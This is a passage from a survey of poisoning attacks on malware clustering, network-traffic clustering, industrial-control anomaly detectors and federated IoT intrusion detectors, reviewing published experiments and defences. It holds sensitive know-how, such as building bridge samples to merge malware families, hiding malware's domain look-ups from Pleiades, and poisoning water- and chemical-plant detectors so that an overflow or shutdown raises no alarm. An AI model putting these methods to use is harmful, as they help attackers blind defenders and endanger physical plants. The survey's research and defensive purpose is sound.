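| Crussell and Kegelmeyer | DBSCAN | Up to 8 apps added per merger if T = 0.8 and MinPts = 2 or 3 | Data, features, algorithm and settings | Each bridge merges two clusters |
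| Villani and colleagues | HDBSCAN\* | 1% altered (digits) | Data and algorithm | AMI falls to 0.15 |
| Villani and colleagues | Complete linkage | 10% altered (digits) | Data, but poison designed for HDBSCAN\* | AMI falls to 0.69 |

These tests were small, mostly with a few hundred to a few thousand items, whereas AnDarwin's full collection had 265,000 apps. The researchers also often chose data that was easy to cluster. Biggio and colleagues kept the digit images closest to the average for each digit, and Villani and colleagues picked pairs of classes that the algorithms separated best. This makes the damage easy to see, but real data may contain stray items that already form part of a bridge between clusters, or clusters that overlap so much that poisoning makes the results little worse.

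In every study, the attacker had either the victim's data or a sample from the same source. Biggio and colleagues point out that a malware author could collect similar samples with honeypots. An outsider seems less likely to be able to query the victim's algorithm 110 times with altered versions of the whole data set.

An attacker must also produce a real object that matches the calculated point. Malware authors can easily make a program send more web requests, so the malware test is fairly realistic in this respect. Someone attacking AnDarwin might add code that the app never runs. Cinà and colleagues, by contrast, changed the numbers that a neural network had computed from photographs, and Villani and colleagues did the same with numbers computed from newsgroup messages. An attacker would still have to find a message that produces those numbers, and there may not be one. Researchers who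 later attacked Malheur, a malware-clustering program, had to deal with this problem directly.

### Defences

Guralnik, Moran and colleagues (2017) argue that security engineers need to design around the weaknesses of hierarchical clustering, but few of these studies tested a defence.

Stricter settings make bridges harder to build. In AnDarwin, raising T from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the number of bridge apps needed from 8 to 18. But Crussell and Kegelmeyer warn that raising T or MinPts can make the tool miss plagiarised apps.

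Crussell and Kegelmeyer had more success with removing the bridge apps. They simulated attacks on one part of the data, trained a classifier to recognise the added apps by several measures of how unusual each app is, and tested it on another part. Training with as few as five simulated mergers restored detection almost completely in one test, even when the attacker had made many more. The clean-up was less reliable after many mergers if the attacker began with the clusters that contained the most original apps. In each test, they trained the classifier on the same merging strategy that the attacker used, which a defender is unlikely to know in advance. They left tests with differing strategies to future work.

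Cinà and colleagues ran k-means 20 times on the same poisoned data, each time from a random start, and kept the result with the best-separated clusters. Their attack still sharply reduced the quality of the clustering.

Switching to complete linkage or Ward's method would have stopped most of the damage from Sonic's poison at 1%. The switch would protect less against an attacker who knew about it, since Biggio and Roli designed an attack for complete linkage, and Chhabra and colleagues moved 24 items to different clusters under Ward's method by altering one item.

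Another approach is to change the algorithm. Jiang, Jang and Nachum (2019) prove in *Robustness Guarantees for Density Clustering* that a simple modification of DBSCAN tolerates some adversarial contamination. Their experiments suggest that the modified algorithm may be useful in practice.

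## Attacks built from working malware and real network queries

The simulated attacks on clustering mostly left open how an attacker would turn a calculated point into a real program or network query.

### From a list of numbers back to a program

A clustering tool compares programs by their feature vectors, which are lists of measurements such as how many web requests a program sends. Many programs can share one vector, and some vectors match no program. Suppose one feature records whether a program opens a file and another whether it writes to one. If a program has to open a file before writing to it, no program can have a 1 for writing and a 0 for opening. An attacker whose calculations produce that combination has to settle for a similar vector that a real program can have.

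Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four things that an attacker must consider. The first is which changes they can make automatically, since they may be able to add code but not remove it. The altered program must also still do its job, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any processing that comes before the learner, such as the removal of unused code. A change may also have side effects, because code that adds one behaviour often brings others, which move the feature vector in directions the attacker didn't plan.

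*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) concludes that this gap between changing numbers and changing working programs makes attacks on malware detectors much harder than attacks in other fields. Such attacks are still practical. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically altered thousands of Android apps to get past a leading malware classifier, in a few minutes each on average. *PAD* (2023) reports preliminary experiments on one set of Android features in which side effects did not notably weaken the attack.

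All three studies concern evasion, where the altered program must still do harm. A poisoning sample only has to look malicious enough for the defender to include it in the collection.

### How Malheur compares programs

Malheur is an open-source tool that groups malware by what it does when it runs. Malware writers can produce many variants of a program's code, but the variants tend to behave alike. Rieck, Trinius and colleagues (2009) described the tool's methods in *Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning*. Its documentation suggests using it to analyse incoming malware daily and to filter out known behaviour before anyone inspects a sample by hand.

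Each program first runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. Malheur gives every kind of event, or every short sequence of events, its own place in the vector. The entry is 1 if the event occurs at all and 0 if it doesn't. Malheur then scales all vectors to the same length, so that it can compare busy programs with quiet ones. If two programs show a and b kinds of event, and c of these are common to both, the distance between them is

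√(2 − 2c/√(ab)).

This distance is 0 for programs with the same events and about 1.41 for programs with none in common. Two programs that each show ten kinds of event and share eight are 0.63 apart. Malheur feeds these distances into hierarchical clustering, with either single or complete linkage.

### Poisoning Malheur

*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) adapted the bridge search from the earlier simulations to this tool. A bridge point normally lies halfway between two items, but here the halfway point would have fractional entries, and moving towards it could remove behaviour that the malware needs. The attacker is therefore allowed only to add behaviour. Each poisoned sample starts as a copy of real malware and gains events from a second sample until it is about equally far from both.

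In the example, adding one program's two extra events to a copy of the other would produce a sample at a distance of 0.42 from each program. With a cutoff of 0.49, single linkage then joins all three into one cluster. If the programs shared only five of their ten events, the combined sample would be 0.61 from both and would form its own cluster.

The attacker in these tests knew the data, the features, the algorithm and the cutoff. Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker who didn't know the cutoff could assume a lower one and use more samples. They ran the attack on a public set of 3,131 samples collected up to August 2009 and on 657 samples from five families common in 2013. In each of five repetitions, they used a random half of the data to set the cutoff and poisoned the other half.

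| | Older samples | 2013 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in the poisoned half | about 1,565 | 329 |
| Kinds of event | 85 | 78 |
| Average cutoff | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Effect of the strongest bridge attack | 40 clusters fall to 5 with 2% poison and to 1 with 5% | Some clusters merge, then the attack stalls |
| Effect of random additions | None on existing clusters | None on existing clusters |

For the older samples, 2% is only about 30 poisoned programs and 5% is about 80. The random baseline also used copies of real malware, but with randomly chosen extra behaviour. As in the simulations, each copy just formed its own cluster.

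Biggio and colleagues also measured clustering quality by the F-measure, which is high when each cluster contains one family and each family stays in one cluster. With the 2013 samples, the F-measure stayed between 52% and 72% under every attack. It fell much further with the older samples, where the strongest attacks eventually put all the families in one cluster. One version of the attack used the true family names to choose its bridges and did no better than the others, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true families.

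The damage to the 2013 samples was still considerable. About 31,000 pairs of samples changed, or 58% of all the pairs in the data. The paper reports this as 250 pairs, but 250 is the equivalent value on the square-root measure used in the earlier simulations.

Biggio and colleagues think the attack stalled because the smaller number of features gave the attacker fewer ways to build a bridge, and they suggest restricting the features as a possible defence. But the difference between 85 and 78 features is small, and the two data sets also differ in age, size and number of families. The higher cutoff should have made bridges easier to build. Removing features from one data set and changing nothing else would be a better test.

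Bridge attacks mostly split malware clusters in the earlier simulations, but merged them here. This is probably because the simulated algorithm chose a new cutoff after every added point, while Malheur kept the cutoff that the researchers had set on clean data.

Biggio and colleagues made the attack easier by recording only single events, with little detail about each. If the features are sequences of two events, inserting an event in the middle of a program's activity can break up an existing pair, so an addition may also remove a feature. Biggio and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers can produce artificial sequences of system calls.

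The researchers also switched off Malheur's prototypes, a small set of typical samples that it can cluster in place of the full data. Choosing prototypes works rather like complete linkage, and adding bridge points doesn't work against complete linkage, so they expected the attack to need substantial changes with prototypes on. The fall from 40 clusters to one is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an operator who uses prototypes.

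The poisoned samples came from working malware, but the researchers added the extra behaviour only to the feature vectors. They don't report building the modified programs or running them through the sandbox. Adding behaviour to a program is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how often side effects would have stopped a bridge from working.

### Clustering failed domain look-ups

Queries are easier to produce than programs. Some malware finds its controller through a domain generation algorithm, which produces a long list of domain names each day. The attacker registers only a few of them, so most of the look-ups fail. Machines infected with the same malware look up many of the same unregistered names, and a network operator can see these shared failures.

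*Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Monrose and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on Pleiades, a commercially deployed system that uses this pattern. Pleiades builds a graph linking each machine to the names it failed to find, then groups names that the same machines looked up. A classifier uses the spelling of the names in each group to match them to a known malware family or label the family as new.

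Chen and colleagues built their own version and ran it on 12 days of traffic from a large telecommunications company. On an average day, 262,000 machines looked up 1.8 million different names that didn't exist. The system found 12 new malware families, and the researchers also found real but unsuccessful attempts to evade it.

They tested three ways of grouping the names. Community discovery looks for parts of the graph with many links inside and few leading out. Spectral clustering, the original method, compresses the table of machines and names to a few dimensions and clusters the result. The third method, node2vec, takes random walks through the graph and gives similar coordinates to names that appear close together on those walks.

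The attackers had one of three levels of knowledge. The weakest knew only their own infected machines and public information. The middle group also had traffic from another network, a university with 8,782 machines. The strongest had the defender's own data. All knew the algorithms and settings, and could check their results with the classifier or a substitute for it.

Chen and colleagues classify their attacks as evasion because they assume that the defender chose the settings and trained the classifier on clean data. But the system clusters each day's traffic afresh, and that traffic includes the attacker's queries. In the clustering step, the attacker is therefore changing the data from which the system learns its groups, much as in the Malheur study.

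### Adding noise to the groups

In one of the attacks, infected machines also look up meaningless names that resemble harmless ones, in the same pattern as the names the malware actually uses. The two kinds look alike in the graph, so the clustering groups them together and the classifier gets a misleading mixture. The fake flows that defeated worm filters worked similarly.

The table shows the share of clusters that the classifier labelled correctly when the attacker had the least knowledge and added one false name for each real one.

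| Method | Before the attack | After the attack | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering | 99.6% | 0% | Used for retraining |
| Community discovery | 80% | 2% | 98% |
| node2vec | 89% | 0.8% | 98% |

Attackers with better knowledge did no more damage. With spectral clustering, the classifier's median confidence in the correct family fell to 0% under the weakest attacker and 10% under the strongest.

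The extra look-ups could attract attention, so Chen and colleagues compared infected machines with the rest of the network. About 91% of the infected machines were already among the 5% with the most failed names, and the attack hardly changed their rank. The others rose on average from the 70th percentile to the 89th, or to the 94th with two false names for each real one. Investigating every machine above the 95th percentile would mean checking about 13,000 machines a day on this network.

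Retraining the classifier on noisy clusters worked well, as the last column shows. When the attacker doubled the noise, the retrained classifiers mislabelled only 7.3% of clusters on average. False positive rates rose from at most 0.32% for any family to as much as 1.64%. But the classifiers had been trained on this kind of noise, and Chen and colleagues expect new kinds to require more retraining. The defence also leaves the clusters contaminated, so it may not help an analyst who reads them directly.

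### Making a group too small to see

The other attack uses fewer queries. If infected machines look up fewer names in common, their group can become too weak a pattern for spectral clustering to keep when it compresses the data. The group's names then end up in one huge cluster with tens of thousands of unrelated names.

The researchers tested this on one group of ten machines and 618 names that belonged to a single malware family. They tried every combination of how many names the malware kept and how many machines looked up each name. With the original setting of 35 dimensions, 75% of the combinations hid the group, so an attacker who picked a combination at random would probably succeed. An attacker with the defender's data could pick a combination that was certain to work.

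Malware that hides by trying fewer names is easier to cut off from its controller. Chen and colleagues measured this by density, the share of all possible machine-to-name links that the malware used. The density was 0.48 before the attack.

| Dimensions kept by the defender | Highest density that stayed hidden | Links the attacker must give up |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.61 | None |
| 50 | 0.45 | 6% |
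| 80 | 0.26 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 79% |
| 300 | 0.26 | 46% |

The usual method is to stop adding dimensions when more would explain little more of the data, which led to 35. With 35 dimensions, the attacker could hide while using more links than before. Chen and colleagues recommend 200 and report that better settings cut the success rate of random choices to 25%. The last row shows that keeping even more dimensions doesn't always help, so an operator would have to test several settings against the attack.

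With node2vec, 71% of combinations worked at one setting, but many succeeded only by luck because the random walks differ each time. The malware evaded detection reliably only if it cut its names from 618 to 40 or let only one machine look up each name. In another comparison, shorter walks reduced the success rate from 62% to 51%. The researchers didn't run the attack on community discovery, arguing that it would be impractical because nearly every infected machine would need its own list of names.

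Network size also mattered. Most combinations failed with only 10% of the machines, while a small group was easier to hide in the full network. An attacker who practices on a smaller network will therefore tend to be overcautious. Every combination that worked on the university's traffic also worked on the telecommunications company's.

### How much the practical constraints matter

Neither study measured how much its constraints weakened the attack, because neither ran the same attack on the same data without them. The Malheur results suggest that the effect varies. Being limited to additions didn't stop the attack from working on the older samples, but it may explain why the attack on the 2013 samples stalled. In the simulations on bare vectors, the attacker could always place a point exactly where it was needed to bridge two clusters.

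Against Pleiades, malware can look up any domain name, but the attacker can't calculate where clustering will place that name, because its coordinates depend on the traffic of every machine in the network. The attackers who knew least still did well, so these results are more worrying in practice than the Malheur ones, where the attacker knew everything.

These attacks may not carry over to other graphs. As Chen and colleagues note, a malicious email attachment has to make certain system calls to infect a machine, so the attacker can't remove the links that represent those calls. On other systems, adding links may be the difficult part.

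### What an analyst loses

Fully analysing one malware sample by hand can take hours or days, according to *ClarAVy* (2025), which presents a tool for naming malware families. Clustering saves much of that work because analysts work faster when they receive similar samples together (Jurečková, Jureček and Stamp, *Online Clustering of Known and Emerging Malware Families*, 2024). The usual way to find new families is to filter out known malware with a classifier and cluster the rest (Mocko et al., *Clustering Malware at Scale*, 2025). Clustering errors therefore mostly affect samples that nobody understands yet.

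When the poisoning reduces 40 clusters to five, an analyst who examines one sample from each cluster sees at most five kinds of behaviour. A new family may go unexamined because it shares a cluster with an old one. Biggio and colleagues add that the defender may miss more malware, raise more false alarms, or have trouble finding the right removal tool. Pleiades can fail more completely, since a group hidden among tens of thousands of other names produces no report.

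An operator with a stable cluster count for comparison would easily notice a fall from 40 clusters to five. Merging two chosen families would be much less obvious. Crussell and Kegelmeyer observe that analysts often work with data of uncertain origin and have little idea what the clusters should look like without an attack.

Neither study tested how analysts respond to poisoned clusters or how long they would take to notice the poisoning. Biggio and colleagues didn't try to detect the added samples, although a program that combines the behaviour of two families might look odd. Analysts could check the clusters against antivirus results, which researchers usually use to name families. A cluster with many different names would be suspicious, but this check is weakest for new families, which have no established name.

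Later research has done little to fill these gaps. *Malware Clustering in the Wild* (Raguvir S, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes malware designed to defeat clustering as an emerging concern, and leaves the behaviour of clustering algorithms under attack to future work. It also found that k-means is the most common algorithm in the field, and that most studies use thousands or tens of thousands of samples, whereas operators may receive millions of files and records a day. The Malheur attack targeted single linkage on fewer than 1,600 samples, so its percentages may be a poor guide to the systems now in use.

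## Tests on industrial control and IoT detectors

In an industrial plant the training data are sensor readings, so an attacker who has taken over one sensor can poison the data by reporting false values, whereas poisoning a collection of malware requires supplying programs. But the plant's controllers act on the same data, so the false readings also change the physical process that the detector monitors.

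### How a water-plant detector works

Most studies in this field use data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The data set contains 51 sensor readings and pump or valve states for every second of seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks. In a typical attack, a false sensor reading shows that a tank is nearly empty, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows.

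Physics ties the readings together. If water flows into a tank and none flows out, the level should rise. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, used an autoencoder to learn such relationships from short sequences of readings. Other detectors predict the next readings from earlier ones. Either way, the error at moment k is the largest gap between the real and the calculated value on any sensor, and the detector raises an alarm if

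min ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖∞ > τ,

where the minimum covers every moment in a short detection window. The error must therefore stay above the threshold τ for the whole window, which prevents false alarms from brief spikes.

Pumps wear out and sensors lose their calibration, so a model of the plant goes out of date. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite a comparison of two data sets recorded at different times from the same test plant. The plant had changed so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless without retraining.

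The attacker in these studies replaces or reprograms a remote sensor, or sends false data over its cable. The attacker can't reach the protected network behind the controller, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value. The detector retrains only on readings that set off no alarm. The researchers assume the attacker knows the model and the retraining schedule, on the grounds that states often sponsor attacks on industrial plants.

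### Two ways to calculate the poison

The simpler method, interpolation, is a boiling-frog attack with a fixed destination. Suppose a level sensor normally reads 0.1 at a certain point in the plant's cycle, the attacker wants it to read 0.9, and the threshold is 0.2. The attacker, working on a copy of the detector, first tries a reading halfway between, 0.5. That sets off an alarm, so they try smaller steps until one passes. After retraining on it, the detector reproduces a slightly higher level, and the next false reading can be higher still. The attack itself passes once the detector reproduces at least 0.7. If x is the last accepted sequence of readings, the next candidate is

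x + rate × (x_attack − x)/2.

The algorithm lowers the rate after an alarm and raises it after a success.

Back-gradient poisoning doesn't assume that the best route is a straight line. It searches for the poison P that minimises

L(x_attack, w), where w are the weights after training on the clean data and P.

Here L is the detector's error on the planned attack. The poisoned and normal readings must both stay below the alarm threshold. To improve a poisoned reading, the attacker needs to know how changing it would alter the weights, and how the new weights would alter L. The algorithm works this out by starting from the final weights and reversing the many small training updates one at a time, adding up the poisoned reading's influence as it goes. It then changes the reading in the direction that lowers L.

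Both methods have to account for overlapping sequences. One false reading appears in several sequences, so it affects the detector's calculations for the moments before and after it. Each poison sample therefore has to cover at least one full cycle of a periodic signal.

### From resistance to successful attacks

In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai tried both methods on ten SWaT attacks. They scaled the data so that each sensor's training values ran from 0 to 1. Many attacks went far outside that range; in one, a level sensor read 1.814. They considered attacks this large impossible to hide and tried smaller versions, but could hide only four of the ten. One of the four needed no poison because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 exposed it. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

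Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors are more robust to poisoning than neural networks that classify images or malware. They suggested that physical laws leave little room for manipulation, and that their network had too few weights to classify an attack as normal without also misclassifying normal data.

The 2021 paper used the same two methods on seven of the ten attacks and hid all seven in at least one setting. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added three attacks on two other water systems. Two were on BATADAL, a simulated distribution network, and one was on WADI, a scaled-down physical one. They tested every attack with four sequence lengths, from 2 to 30 readings. The two BATADAL attacks falsify the same sensor in the same way, so the table counts them as one.

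| Data | Interpolation: successes | Interpolation: poison samples | Back-gradient: successes | Back-gradient: poison samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 25 of 28 | 1 to 39 | 20 of 28 | 1 to 21 |
| BATADAL | 4 of 4 | 1 to 8 | 3 of 4 | 1 to 40 |
| WADI | 3 of 4 | 1 to 3 | 4 of 4 | 18 to 135 |

Some attacks needed many poison samples. In a test on artificial waves, one attack took 85, when the clean training set was only as long as ten. In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues still credited the detectors with "a certain inherent robustness", because an attack that long might be noticed or be overtaken by normal changes in the plant.

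### What changed between the studies

Neither later paper cites the 2020 one or explains why its conclusion differs. The threshold doesn't explain the difference, because the later tests used 0.2 or the stricter 0.1. The number of sensors doesn't either, because the 2020 and 2021 tests both included a model with the same four signals. In 2020, a model using them resisted even reduced versions of two attacks on the first tank, but in 2021 poisoning hid both attacks from such a model.

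The most likely explanation is how the researchers built the attacks. In 2020 they used the recorded attack values, many of which were far outside anything in the training data. They also didn't know what the sensors would have read without the attack, so they worked backwards from the attack to find a starting point for the poison. In 2021 they applied similar manipulations to normal recordings, so they knew the true values, and they changed no reading by more than the width of the sensor's normal range. They also dropped three of the earlier attacks, including two in which a flow sensor had deviated by more than 22 times that width.

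The tests on artificial waves support this explanation. In both papers, the attacker could add much more to the signal at its lowest point, where the false value stayed within the normal range, than at its peak. In the 2021 paper, the limits for back-gradient poisoning were about 0.9 at the lowest point and 0.4 at the peak. An attacker can evidently make such a detector accept a normal value at the wrong time more easily than a value outside the normal range.

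The detectors were also retrained differently. The 2020 detector was retrained on its clean data plus the poison, while the later one continued training on the poison and only the last part of the clean data. The later mixture may have helped the attacker, though the researchers say that other mixtures didn't change their overall findings. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

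The later result matters more for safety. To make a tank overflow, the attacker needs only a low reading while the tank is full, and low readings are normal at other times.

### Poisoning a plant that reacts

These tests used edited recordings, so the plant couldn't respond to the poison. Kravchik and colleagues included the plant's response by using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant in which gases react to form two liquid products. The simulated attacker wanted to force a shutdown by falsifying one sensor's readings.

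In one of the four attacks, a sensor overstated the flow out of a vessel for almost three hours, so the controller partly closed a valve. When the sensor went back to reporting the true, lower flow, the controller reopened the valve. The resulting surge overfilled the next vessel and triggered a safety shutdown.

Poisoning the detector before the attack was difficult because each false reading changed the process, which changed the other sensors' readings and could set off an alarm. A false reading could also shut the plant down too early. The researchers trained one model to predict how the other readings would respond and another to predict shutdowns. They injected poison only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was below about 40%, and launched the attack only when it was above 80%.

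All four attacks succeeded, each using 4 to 11 poison samples. In three cases, poisoning removed every alarm. In the fourth, it cut the number of alarms from 349 to 71, and the remaining alarms came just before the shutdown, too late to help the operator.

This is stronger evidence than edited recordings, but the attacker depended on the simulator. The shutdown models used between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack. Someone attacking a real plant couldn't practise on it like that and would need an accurate simulation. Back-gradient poisoning was too erratic for the researchers to use here.

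### Defences and the attacker's knowledge

Lowering the threshold was the simplest defence. On SWaT, the operator could set it as low as 0.05 without false alarms, so the default of 0.2 made poisoning easier than it needed to be. At 0.1, interpolation could hide one of the gradual attacks only when the detector used sequences of two readings. Longer sequences also usually made poisoning harder, and they only slightly reduced the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. It fell from 0.846 with 1 reading to 0.824 with 40.

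Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors together on artificial data, one using short sequences and the other using long ones. Hiding an attack of size 0.5 took 8 poison samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone and 62 against both together. The poisoning still worked against the pair, but it would have taken far longer.

The attacker's knowledge of the network also mattered. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests on a convolutional network, although it reduced that network's error on the attack by a similar amount. Poison transferred better between autoencoders that differed only in their training method. In the paper's table, 13 of 16 successful attacks carried over to one alternative method and 9 of 16 to another. The paper's text reports these rates as 40% and 28%, apparently from counting each success twice in the total.

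### Eleven detectors on the same water data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, considered a different way for attack data to enter the training set. Many operators train a detector offline on archived records. A labelling mistake or a compromised archive can put attack data among the normal rows without that data first having to get past the current detector.

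The benchmark tested eleven detectors on SWaT with three kinds of contamination. Random injection adds attack rows picked at random. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack rows closest to the average normal row. Feature noise changes existing normal rows slightly, typically by 15% of each measurement's standard deviation. The amount of contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training rows.

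The researchers set each threshold on clean, labelled data to maximise the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that are real attacks and R is the share of attacks that the detector catches. The last column of the table gives the largest loss in any of the twelve contaminated settings.

| Detector | What its score measures | F1, clean data | Attacks missed, clean data | Worst loss of F1 |
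|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reproduction error on sequences of 30 rows | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with the 20 nearest rows | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to 10 neighbouring rows | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reproduction error on single rows | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest row | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
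| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Remainder outside the normal subspace | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each measurement separately | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance to clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits that isolate a row | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
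| Minimum covariance determinant | Robust Mahalanobis distance | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection of 1% reduced the local outlier factor's score from 0.876 to 0.398, nearest neighbours' from 0.848 to 0.335 and the angle-based detector's from 0.874 to 0.305. The LSTM autoencoder, a network with a memory for sequences, fell from 0.881 to 0.440, close to its lowest score at any injection rate. The plain autoencoder declined gradually, to about 0.566 at 10%.

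Contamination lowered the scores of the three neighbour-based detectors to between 0.20 and 0.22 in their worst settings, which made them practically worthless. A program that flagged every row would do about as well, scoring 0.217 (2 × 0.1214/1.1214), because attacks made up 12.14% of the test rows.

A nearest-neighbour detector is fragile for the same reason that it does well on clean data. It compares a new row with a handful of similar training rows, so it detects small departures, but five similar attack rows are enough to make it classify an attack as normal. PCA fits its directions to all the training rows, about 277,000, and a few thousand rows from many different attacks barely change them. In the traffic experiments, chaff could turn PCA's subspace because the chaff's variance was concentrated on one route. Isolation forest builds each tree from only 256 random rows, of which two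 or three would be attack rows at the 1% budget.

The test design probably exaggerated the collapse. For all detectors except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the rows at random, so rows from the same attack ended up in both the training and the test data. The three neighbour-based detectors trained on a sample of 50,000 rows. At the 1% budget, that sample would contain about 500 attack rows, an average of about 14 from each of the 36 attacks, and many of them would be nearly identical to test rows. A detector contaminated with earlier attacks might still catch a new kind of attack.

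The test was lenient in other respects, because the threshold came from clean, correctly labeled data, which an operator with a contaminated archive may not have. At the setting used, the usual boundary of the one-class support vector machine can leave at most 1% of the training rows outside. With the 10% budget, at least 89% of the injected rows would therefore lie inside it. The benchmark replaced that boundary with a cutoff chosen from clean data, so the loss was only 0.068.

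The researchers also didn't optimise the contamination against a particular detector. Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection at low budgets, probably because the rows closest to the average came from only a few attacks. Feature noise had little effect, but the researchers tested only one very low level of it. The benchmark therefore gives no reason to expect PCA to withstand an attacker who knows how it works. It also covers only one plant, and the researchers tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others.

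PCA's stability is still useful against careless record-keeping. Even after its largest drop, PCA scores about 0.77, far above the LSTM autoencoder with 1% random injection. However, it misses 31% of attacks on clean data.

### An earlier comparison with the opposite ranking

Madani and Vlajic (2018), in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, trained an autoencoder on 812,814 normal records from NSL-KDD, a standard dataset of network connections. They then repeatedly had it classify a batch of normal traffic and attacks, and retrained it on the items it classified as normal with high confidence. Over these rounds, the autoencoder's ability to catch attacks declined less than that of a PCA detector.

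Madani is also an author of the 2026 benchmark, in which PCA lost 0.045 and the plain autoencoder 0.302. The two tests differ in their data, their PCA scores and how attacks entered the training set. In the earlier test, a detector that missed more attacks also received more contamination, so one that started poorly could deteriorate faster. The 2026 benchmark used the same contamination budget for every detector. Neither ranking is likely to hold for all systems.

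### Moving the boundary of a one-class detector

A one-class support vector machine uses a hyperplane to separate normal data from the origin. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines*, describe an attacker who plants distorted anomalies between the origin and the normal data. The detector treats everything in its training set as normal, so the hyperplane moves towards the origin to include them. The detector then accepts anomalies that fall in the newly enclosed region.

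To make a planted anomaly less conspicuous, the attacker moves it part of the way towards a normal target xᵗ by adding

(1 − s)(xᵗ − x),

where s is the severity of the attack. At s = 0.5, each point moves halfway. A higher s leaves it closer to the real anomaly, which drags the boundary further but is easier to notice.

Their proposed defence converts each item into r new features of the form cos(a·x + b), where a and b are random and secret. The operator picks a conversion that packs the training data tightly together, hoping that normal items will mask the distorted ones. An attacker who doesn't know the conversion can't calculate exactly where the boundary will be.

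The supporting theorem is weak because its bound holds whatever the attacker does. It states that ‖w‖ for clean data is at most ‖w‖ for poisoned data plus 3√r/2, but under the paper's definitions each element of w is a weighted average of cosines, so ‖w‖ can't exceed √r. In a check on handwritten digits with 5% of the data distorted, the clean value was about 6% below the bound. But those values were around 2,000 for r = 210, where √r is only 14.5, so the check must have used a different scale from the proof. The paper reports no detection rates, so it doesn't show that the defence catches more attacks.

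*Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, estimates how many poison samples the one-class support vector machine, the local outlier factor and DBSCAN can withstand, and checks the estimates on standard test data. It also uses the drift that poison causes to detect an attack in progress. This works but worsens the anomaly detector's performance.

### Detectors that many homes train together

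Household devices such as cameras and smart plugs send too little traffic for one home to train a good detector quickly. Federated learning lets many homes train a shared detector without sharing their traffic. A gateway in each home trains a local copy and sends its weights to a central server. The server averages them, counting gateways with more data more heavily, and returns the result to every home. Averaging passes on some of what every gateway has learned, unlike micro-model voting, which can ignore traffic that few models accept.

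Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, attacked DÏoT, a federated detector in which gateways learn the normal packet sequences of each type of device. The attacker controls only cheap household devices, which mix a little malicious traffic into their normal traffic. The gateway records the mixture and trains on it. Earlier attacks on federated learning usually required control of the participants that train the models, which in DÏoT are the gateways.

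The tests used normal traffic from 46 devices and attack traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over such devices. Poisoned traffic first has to get past the existing detector. For five types of device, the researchers added malicious packets to windows of 250 packets until the detector raised an alarm. On average, they could add malicious traffic equal to 36.7% of the normal traffic before that happened.

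They then simulated 100 homes with one type of device. When 20 homes were compromised, with poison equal to 35% of their normal traffic, the shared model missed every malicious sample in all 100 homes and raised no false alarms. If the homes had equal amounts of normal traffic, the poison made up about 6.5% of all training data. When 5% or fewer of the homes were compromised, the false negative rate stayed below 100%.

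The server can check for poisoned models without access to the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues tested a defence that sorts the models into two clusters and discards the smaller one. With 25 of 100 homes compromised, the defence removed the poisoned models when the poison equalled 30% of normal traffic. The attacker could evade it by reducing the poison to 20%, and after three rounds of training the shared model missed all the malicious traffic.

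Another defence limits how far any one home can change the shared model and adds random noise to the average. The attack still reached a false negative rate of 100% after four rounds with 20% poison. At the highest noise level, the defence also raised the false positive rate from zero to 5.8%.

The simulated homes all drew their normal traffic from the same recordings of each type of device. Real households differ in how they use their devices, so their clean models would probably vary more, and a poisoned model would be harder to pick out.

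## Experiments on node embeddings, community detection and unlabelled images

Some learners analyze links between people in a social network, between web pages or between bank accounts. Anyone can alter such data through ordinary actions like following an account or ending a friendship, much as infected machines misled Pleiades by looking up extra domain names.

### How one link changes an embedding

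A node embedding gives each node of a network a short vector, so that nodes with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Other programs use the vectors to classify nodes, find groups or predict missing links. The popular method DeepWalk takes random walks through the network and learns the vectors based on which nodes appear close together on those walks, as node2vec does in the Pleiades study.

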